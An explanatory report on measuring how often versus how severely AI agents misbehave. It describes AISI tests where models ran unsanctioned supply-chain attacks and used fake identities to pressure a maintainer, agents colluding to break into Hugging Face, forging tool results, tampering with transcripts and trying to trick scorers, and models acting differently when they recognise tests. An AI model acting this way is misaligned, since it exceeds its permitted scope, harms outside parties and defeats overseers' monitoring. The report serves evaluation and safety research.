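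Most of the 19 actions were part of a sustained effort by one agent. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of incident reports, lists all 19 as one incident. The count for the same few days of testing is therefore 19, 10 or 1, depending on whether the unit is an action, a run or an incident.

The actions also varied widely in severity. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to pressure a real maintainer to approve it. Agents also contacted real people with malicious files, as Scientific American reports, and left behind materials that later agents could reuse. In a count of 19, leaving reusable materials has the same weight as trying to insert malicious code.

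AISI judged each action by its potential to cause real-world harm. The severity would be close to zero if judged by outcome, because the maintainer rejected the code and AISI found no resulting harm. But AISI says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Potential harm is therefore the better guide to how the agent behaved, although grading it requires judgement about what might have happened.

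Deciding what was "unsanctioned" also took some judgement. According to OpenAI, the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how agents could use the open internet. In some runs, the prompt wrongly implied that the challenge had no solution within its scope. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

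### A graded test of one kind of attack

AISI then built a simulation to study this behaviour more systematically. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's models difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. They looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. Another AI model simulated every outside system, so the attacks could do no real damage. The researchers had an AI model write 100 scenarios and ran each five times.

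They recorded which of five stages each run reached:

1. researching an outside project
2. developing and testing an attack
3. creating a fake identity
4. trying to influence a human reviewer
5. delivering malicious code

Only the last three stages have effects outside the scope of the test. The stages work as severity grades, but some agents delivered the code without first trying to influence a reviewer, so more runs may reach stage 5 than stage 4. This can't happen on an exceedance curve, where the share of events never rises as the threshold rises.

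GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). The probability ratio between Astra and Sol is 4.6. The ratio between Astra and GPT-5.5 is infinite, but GPT-5.5 faced only some of the scenarios, and a few more runs might have produced an attack, which would make the ratio finite.

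In AISI's tests, Sol completed a simulated attack in 6.3% of runs and took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 3%. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that it attempted to cheat in 12.6% of AISI's cybersecurity tests, where cheating means any out-of-scope or prohibited action taken to complete the task. These three rates don't contradict each other, because their thresholds and situations differ, and none of them is Sol's general rate of misbehaviour.

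The stages also give an attack the same grade whether or not the agent asked for permission first, a difference a person would probably care about. In the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack in early testing, it asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated message to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked for permission.

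### Why two models don't isolate a cause

Climate attribution compares factual and counterfactual climates that differ only in the cause under study, but Astra and Sol differ in many ways. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes changes ranging from the training data to how OpenAI graded the model's behaviour during training. The ratio of 4.6 therefore can't show which of these changes, if any, raised the rate.

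Astra also commented more often than the older models that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason to attack. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase but can't say how much. The reason Astra gave may not have been the real one, since it sometimes pointed to errors in the simulation that did not exist, and it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real.

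Skill is another possible explanation. Many runs ended while the agent was still trying to create an account, so the share of completed attacks depends on ability as well as on the tendency to attack. In a hypothetical example, two models each attempt an attack in 40% of runs. One succeeds in 75% of its attempts and the other in 15%, so they complete attacks in 30% and 6% of runs. The first completes attacks five times as often, although both are equally likely to try. Comparing how often models reach the early stages of an attack would better reflect tendency alone.

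Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led Astra to attack and added one sentence to the instructions, saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope. Completed attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The model and scenarios stayed the same, so the added sentence is the likely cause of the drop.

Attacks were 6.4 times as likely without the sentence as with it. Treating all the runs as independent gives a rough 95% interval of 2.4 to 17, but the true uncertainty is probably larger because each scenario appears five times. The result applies only to scenarios selected for producing attacks, much as a heatwave study applies only to a region selected for its heat.

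### Capability tests also have grades

AISI also tests whether agents can carry out cyberattacks. These tests measure capability rather than misbehaviour, because the attack is the assigned task, but they still show how a graded result differs from a pass rate.

The Last Ones is an exercise that simulates a 32-step intrusion into a company network. GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Testers can also report the average number of steps completed, which may rank agents differently. In a hypothetical example, two agents each finish 2 of 10 attempts. In the other eight, the first agent stops after step 5 and the second after step 28, so their averages across all ten attempts are 10.4 and 28.8 steps. A third agent that always stops after step 31 has the highest average but never finishes.

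The average includes partial progress, which the completion rate does not measure, but an attacker who needs the final step gains little from completing only the first 31. The steps may also vary in difficulty, so completing 16 is not necessarily half the work.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a harder exercise called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no planted route for an attacker. Two models reached the maximum completion rate. As Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that were not cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

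The completion rate doesn't distinguish the two Astra models, but GPT-6.2 Astra was faster, with a median time of 15.4 hours compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. Success against a real company could be much less likely, because a configuration error gave the models more access than AISI had intended and nobody was defending the network.

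The gap between Sol and Astra makes it more plausible that skill explains part of the difference in completed supply-chain attacks. The two tests require different skills, so the gap doesn't show how large that part is.

### Can a model be both better and worse behaved?

OpenAI's system card describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, meaning it more reliably acts as its developers and users intend. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, Astra received about half as many flags for higher-severity misbehaviour as Sol. But AISI found that Astra completed 4.6 times as many attacks as Sol.

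Both results could be right. AISI measured how often the models misbehave when given a difficult cybersecurity challenge and apparent internet access, whereas OpenAI's tasks are closer to everyday work. Suppose one task in 1,000 resembles AISI's test, and on those tasks Astra misbehaves 29.2% of the time and Sol 6.3%, as AISI found. If Astra misbehaves on 0.07% of other tasks and Sol on 0.2%, their overall rates are about 0.10% and 0.21%. Astra would then misbehave about half as often as Sol overall, but more than four times as often on tasks like AISI's.

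OpenAI's flags may also miss some misbehaviour. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before acting. If the flags relied partly on that reasoning, some of the fall could be due to weaker detection rather than better behaviour.

Most of the other error rates in the system card don't estimate how often errors occur in real use. OpenAI built many of its tests from difficult cases that earlier models had handled badly, and it warns that the error rates don't represent average traffic.

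Its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, do take exposure into account. In one test, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in a set number of attempts. A failure rate of 1% per attempt would give a 63% chance of at least one failure in 100 independent attempts, the same as the chance of at least one 100-year event in a century. Real attackers learn from each attempt, so their chances could be higher.

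### Monitoring of real use

OpenAI's monitoring of the coding agents its staff use comes closer to measuring a frequency for each severity grade. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the system monitored tens of millions of agent records over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation triggered the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and more serious problems such as coherent scheming.

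If "tens of millions" means 20 to 90 million and each record is one conversation, the rate of moderate alerts was between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90,000 conversations. The rate of genuine misbehaviour was lower, because many of the alerts came from the deliberate tests. Zero cases at the highest level in 20 million independent conversations would put the true rate of such cases below about 1 in 7 million, with 95% confidence.

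That limit assumes that the monitor would have caught every case. OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as others they had not. This is some reassurance about misbehaviour that people notice, but it doesn't show how much both the staff and the monitor missed. A competently scheming agent would be the hardest for either to catch. The figures also cover only coding agents used by one company's staff, who may give them different tasks and permissions than the public does.

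OpenAI has since extended misalignment monitoring to all use of Astra outside the company that involves tools. If it published the number of monitored runs alongside the number of alerts at each level, researchers could calculate rates for public use as well.

### Incident databases have no known exposure

Incident databases cover many companies and kinds of harm, but they depend on someone noticing and reporting each event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor that draws on news articles. The monitor separates incidents, where an AI system has caused harm, from hazards, where one could plausibly cause it.

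The distinction between incidents and hazards depends on whether harm occurred, not on how severe it was. A minor injury would be an incident, while an attempted attack on widely used software that failed at the last moment would be a hazard. AISI's supply-chain case would probably also be a hazard, since no harm resulted.

The explanations that accompany entries are AI-generated and may not match the headlines. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Implicated in NSA System Breach* (2026) has "breach" in its title, but its explanation classifies the event as a hazard because a controlled test had found vulnerabilities and nobody had reported that they were exploited. The monitor also has an entry for a product launch, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), although the launch had not led to any reported harm, according to its explanation. Entries therefore partly reflect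 what journalists choose to cover.

A database count has no denominator, because nobody knows how many times people used AI systems without an incident. If reports double in a year, the systems may have become worse, or people may have used them twice as much or become more willing to report problems. Companies may also differ in how much they disclose. AISI published the 19 actions it found, but a tester with weaker monitoring might have missed them.

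Researchers trying to allow for growing attention searched more than 180,000 transcripts from October 2025 to March 2026 and identified 698 cases related to scheming, according to OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026*. According to TBS Graduates' *AI systems increasingly ignore human instructions*, the cases involved agents acting against users' direct orders. Dividing 698 by 180,000 gives 0.4%, but that is not a rate for ordinary use, because people are more likely to share a transcript when something has gone wrong.

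Credible incidents increased 4.9-fold over six months, while online discussion of scheming increased 1.7-fold, which leaves a rise of about 2.9-fold that greater discussion doesn't account for. But discussion is a poor measure of how much people used agents. If people gave agents three times as many tasks over those six months, the rate of incidents per task might not have risen at all.

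## Should an AI failure be attributed by how often it occurs or by how severe it becomes?

Frequency attribution and intensity attribution can both help researchers find what caused a model's failures, which counting the failures doesn't show. Researchers first have to adapt both measures from weather to AI systems.

### Translating the measures

The cause is a stated change to the system, such as a new training method or an added safeguard. The factual system has the change, and the counterfactual system is the same one without it. Exposure is the number of runs. The other definitions then carry over from weather:

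- The exceedance probability is the share of runs that reach a given severity grade or worse.
- The return period counts runs instead of years.
- The probability ratio is the share of runs at or above a grade with the change, divided by the share without it.
- The intensity change is the number of grades by which a failure of a given rarity, such as the 1-in-1,000 failure, moves up or down.

AI developers have an advantage over climate scientists because they can run the counterfactual, for example by switching off a safeguard and repeating the same tasks. A training method is harder to test because a developer has to train a second model without it. Two models trained in the same way may also differ by chance, so comparing a single pair may not be enough to isolate the method's effect.

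A safeguard that works makes failures less likely, so the probability ratio is below 1 and the FAR is negative. A ratio of 0.5, for example, gives a FAR of −1. In this case, one minus the ratio is easier to interpret because it is the share of failures the safeguard prevented.

### Fewer failures, but worse ones

In a hypothetical example, a developer runs a model 100,000 times with a change to its training and 100,000 times without it. Misbehaviour is graded from 1 (mildest) to 5 (worst).

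| Grade | Runs at this grade or worse, without the change | Runs at this grade or worse, with the change | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 400 | 300 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | infinite |

The change halves misbehaviour overall but makes failures of grade 4 or worse five times as frequent. To find the intensity change, the developer ranks each set of runs from worst to best. The 100th run in each ranking is the 1-in-1,000 failure.

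| Rarity of the failure | Grade without the change | Grade with the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 1 | no misbehaviour |
| 1 in 250 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4 | 5 |

This result shows both an improvement and a deterioration, whether measured by frequency or by severity. Common failures became rarer and milder, while rare failures became more frequent and more severe, because the two exceedance curves cross between grades 2 and 3. The choice of threshold therefore matters more here than the choice of measure. A developer who reports only the halving, which is measured at the lowest threshold, leaves out the increase in failures at higher grades.

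A change that makes a model more persistent could plausibly have this effect. The model might make fewer careless mistakes on ordinary tasks but try more drastic methods when it can't complete a task properly.

### The case for frequency

The main advantage of an overall failure rate is that researchers can estimate it well. They only have to decide whether each run counts as misbehaviour, without separating grade 3 from grade 4. Failures at the lowest threshold are also common. In the constructed example, the overall ratio of 0.5 has a 95% interval of about 0.46 to 0.54 if the runs are independent.

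Frequency attribution also suits harms that begin at a threshold, as with the crop that dies at 40°C. If an agent publishes a customer's password, the customer faces much the same danger whether the agent posted it by mistake or stole it through an elaborate attack. The company therefore mainly needs to know how often passwords get out.

However, an overall rate mostly measures the mildest failures. Of the 2,000 failures without the change, 1,600 are grade 1, so a large reduction in that grade can hide an increase in all the serious ones. Researchers can avoid this by counting only failures of grade 4 or worse, but that leaves them with much less data. If the developer had run each version only 1,000 times, it would have expected 20 failures without the change and 10 with it. The chance of seeing even one failure of grade 4 or worse with the change would have been about 22%, so the test would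 probably have shown the lower overall rate but missed the increase in serious failures.

### The case for severity

A few grave failures can do more harm than thousands of minor ones. How much more depends on how the harm grows from one grade to the next, which the grades don't show. The next table is based on the assumption that each grade is a fixed number of times as harmful as the one below, with a grade 1 failure as one unit of harm.

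| Harm of each grade compared with the one below | Total harm without the change | Total harm with the change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2,520 | 1,632 |
| 4 times | 4,040 | 5,068 |
| 10 times | 14,600 | 71,200 |

If harm doubles with each grade, the change reduces total harm by about a third. If harm grows tenfold with each grade, the change multiplies total harm by almost five, and the four grade 5 runs account for more than half of the total. Total harm stays the same when each grade is about 3.3 times as harmful as the one below. The multiple seems likely to be larger for cyberattacks, where the grades might run from an unwanted search to a break-in at another company.

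One objection is that the conclusion depends on very few failures. The ratio of 5 at grade 4 or worse has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 13. At grade 5, the developer saw four failures with the change and none without it. If the change had made no difference, all four would still have occurred with the change one time in 16. Finding no grade 5 failures in 100,000 runs without the change is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000.

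This is a good reason to do more runs, but not to go back to using the overall rate. With a million runs of each version, the developer could expect about 40 grade 5 failures with the change and anywhere from 0 to 30 without it. Testers can also find grave failures more often by concentrating on the situations that produce them, although the resulting rates apply only to those situations.

### Where the comparison with weather fails

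Because severity grades have an order but no units, "one grade worse" has no fixed meaning in the way that "2°C hotter" does.

Grades also make the intensity change unstable. In the constructed example, 100 runs with the change reached grade 3. If only 99 had, the 1-in-1,000 failure would have been grade 2 in both versions and the intensity change zero, while the probability ratio at grade 3 would have moved only from 2 to 1.98. The ratio can therefore be the steadier measure for graded failures, although the intensity change is usually steadier for heat.

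Researchers can largely avoid the problem by reporting the rate at each grade or above. Similarly, cancer drug trials commonly grade side effects from 1 (mild) to 5 (death), and report the share of patients with any side effect alongside the share with grade 3 or worse. Readers can then see whether a drug has fewer side effects overall but more dangerous ones. Some AI failures also have natural units, such as money lost, records exposed or hours of repair work. A change in intensity measured in those units would be as meaningful as one measured in degrees.

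The use of an AI system can also grow tenfold in months, whereas weather accumulates only one year of exposure per year. With the change in the constructed example, a grade 5 failure happens about once in 25,000 runs. A company that runs the model 10,000 times has a 33% chance of seeing at least one, and a company that runs it 100,000 times has a 98% chance. The worst failure on record would therefore probably become more severe as use grew, even if the model stayed the same.

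Dividing the number of failures by the number of runs corrects for this if we want to know whether the model changed. Anyone planning for the harm also needs to know the total number of failures, which still rises fivefold if a safeguard halves the failure rate while use grows tenfold.

Runs may also influence one another, as they did in AISI's cybersecurity challenge. Suppose 21 of the 25 runs with the change that reached grade 4 or worse came from one batch of agents that copied each other. Those 25 runs would then count as only five separate events, the batch and four others. If the five runs without the change were all separate, the ratio for separate events would be 1, not 5. AI testers could isolate batches of runs from one another and keep only the worst run from each, just as weather analysts keep only the hottest day of each year, but they would need many batches.

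Finally, an AI system may act differently when it recognises a test, whereas measuring a heatwave does not change it. Suppose a model fails in 0.1% of the runs it recognises as tests and 1% of all other runs, including ordinary use. At first it recognises 20% of tests, so testers measure a failure rate of 0.82%. After a change to its training it recognises 80%, and they measure 0.28%. The change appears to have prevented two thirds of the failures, although the rate in ordinary use is still 1%.

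### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

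OpenAI had launched the agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test. Each agent had to use a specified weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of data, called a flag. Some tasks were impossible, and the agents assigned to them looked for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for each other in a shared software repository. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

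Most of the agents hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could trick it. They had already worked out how to calculate the flags, but believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so they could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone. The attack was therefore as severe as it was partly because the agents had mistaken beliefs about the test.

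### How often did agents join the attack?

The frequency depends on how many agents OpenAI launched. Wijk and colleagues put the number at tens of thousands or more, and OpenAI redacted some of the figures. If OpenAI launched 20,000 to 90,000 agents, between 0.8% and 3.5% of them joined.

The missing figures matter even more for comparing models, which requires knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. If OpenAI launched the same number of agents on each model, those using the research model were 19 times as likely to join. If 95% of all the agents launched used the research model, agents on the two models were equally likely to join.

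The agents also influenced one another. About 20% of those on the board took part until one agent showed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, after which participation rose quickly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined. One agent acknowledged in its reasoning that the attack was out of scope but continued, citing the impossible task and "peers doing it".

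The 700 agents all took part in a single attack, and a repeat of the same test might produce no attack, or one with thousands of agents. Treating the agents as independent would therefore give a 95% interval that is too narrow, only about 7% either side of 700.

It also isn't obvious what counts as one attack. OpenAI found that agents had already set up a message board during training in May and gained administrator access to the shared repository on 26 June. On 19 July, agents broke into parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure. These events were linked, since the research model was in training while the first board existed, and the agents on 19 July used key material that earlier agents had left behind. The count could therefore be one incident or four, and neither would give a reliable rate.

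### How severe was the attack?

OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrative access across several server clusters.

Few of the 700 agents took the worst actions in the attack. One agent found working Hugging Face credentials and later the first way to read files on the servers, and hundreds of others joined in after another agent reproduced its method. Grading every agent on the whole attack would overstate what most of them did, but grading each only on its own actions would understate what they achieved together, which probably none could have achieved alone. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model rate transcript entries from 1 to 5 for how important or interesting they were, not how harmful.

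Making agents misbehave less often might not have made the failure much less severe. If half of the agents had refused to join, the chance that the agent with the key discoveries took part might also have halved. But if that agent had taken part, the remaining 350 agents could still have copied its method and done similar damage.

Some agents held back. One refused to take part, and another avoided rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's servers. A third vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But ethical concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent alerted a human in the transcripts.

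The attack may also have stopped before it reached its worst, so the recorded damage is a lower bound on how severe the attack could have become. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at once, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### What made it more likely or more severe?

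OpenAI was testing the models without the safeguards it uses in its products. After the incident, it built a test of how often models working on ExploitGym compromise systems outside their task. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall to less than 1% of its original level when the models ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. The lighter research set-up would then have a probability ratio of over 100 and a FAR above 0.99. This comparison is the closest thing to a counterfactual for the incident, but the figure is a best case, and OpenAI names the product as ChatGPT in one place and Codex in another. The comparison also doesn't show whether the remaining compromises were less severe.

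Another safeguard, used in some products, is more directly relevant to severity. A second model reviews risky actions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI ran this reviewer on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. Blocking them might have ended the attack early. But no one can tell from the records what the agents would have tried next, and they had repeatedly found ways around other barriers.

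Impossible tasks probably made the attack more likely. No model has solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Working time may explain part of this difference, because OpenAI also found that agents used the board more when they had longer to work, and agents may work longest on the hardest tasks. The unsolved tasks may not be the same as the impossible ones, either. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, but only 22% of its tasks are unsolved, so some of the recorded solutions may have been undetected cheating.

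The evidence on training comes closest to the constructed example. OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model and found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant. The rate of more serious communication, such as sharing data that the agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply, which a developer watching only the overall rate would have missed. The ratio of the late-training rate to the early-training rate would be about 1 for all unauthorised communication and well above 1 for the serious kind.

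That comparison shows when the behaviour became more serious, but not which part of the training caused the change. OpenAI thinks training agents to collaborate through an official tool led them to improvise channels of their own, and that later training reinforced this behaviour. Testing this would require a similar model trained without the tool.

### What the records leave out

The agents also made the record less reliable by faking tool results in at least 96 of the transcripts, mostly while testing ways to deceive the scorer. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with Wijk and colleagues' finding unless the two refer to different logs. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious fakes, but acknowledge that they could have missed subtler ones.

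Even a simple count depended on judgement. A strict search found that at least 20% of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier searches with looser criteria found around 50%. Wijk and colleagues also relied on GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the searching. It made errors that they noticed only later, and because it was one of the two models in the attack, they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

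OpenAI also limited what Wijk and colleagues could investigate. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives the period covered as 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give it as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all their transcripts date from 7 July or later. The May message board and the break-in on 19 July were out of scope, so the investigation couldn't establish whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

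According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour. The agreement with OpenAI excluded both questions. Answering them would require running repeated, isolated batches with and without a single change, and grading the severity of the worst outcome in each batch. Nobody can currently do this for the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it.
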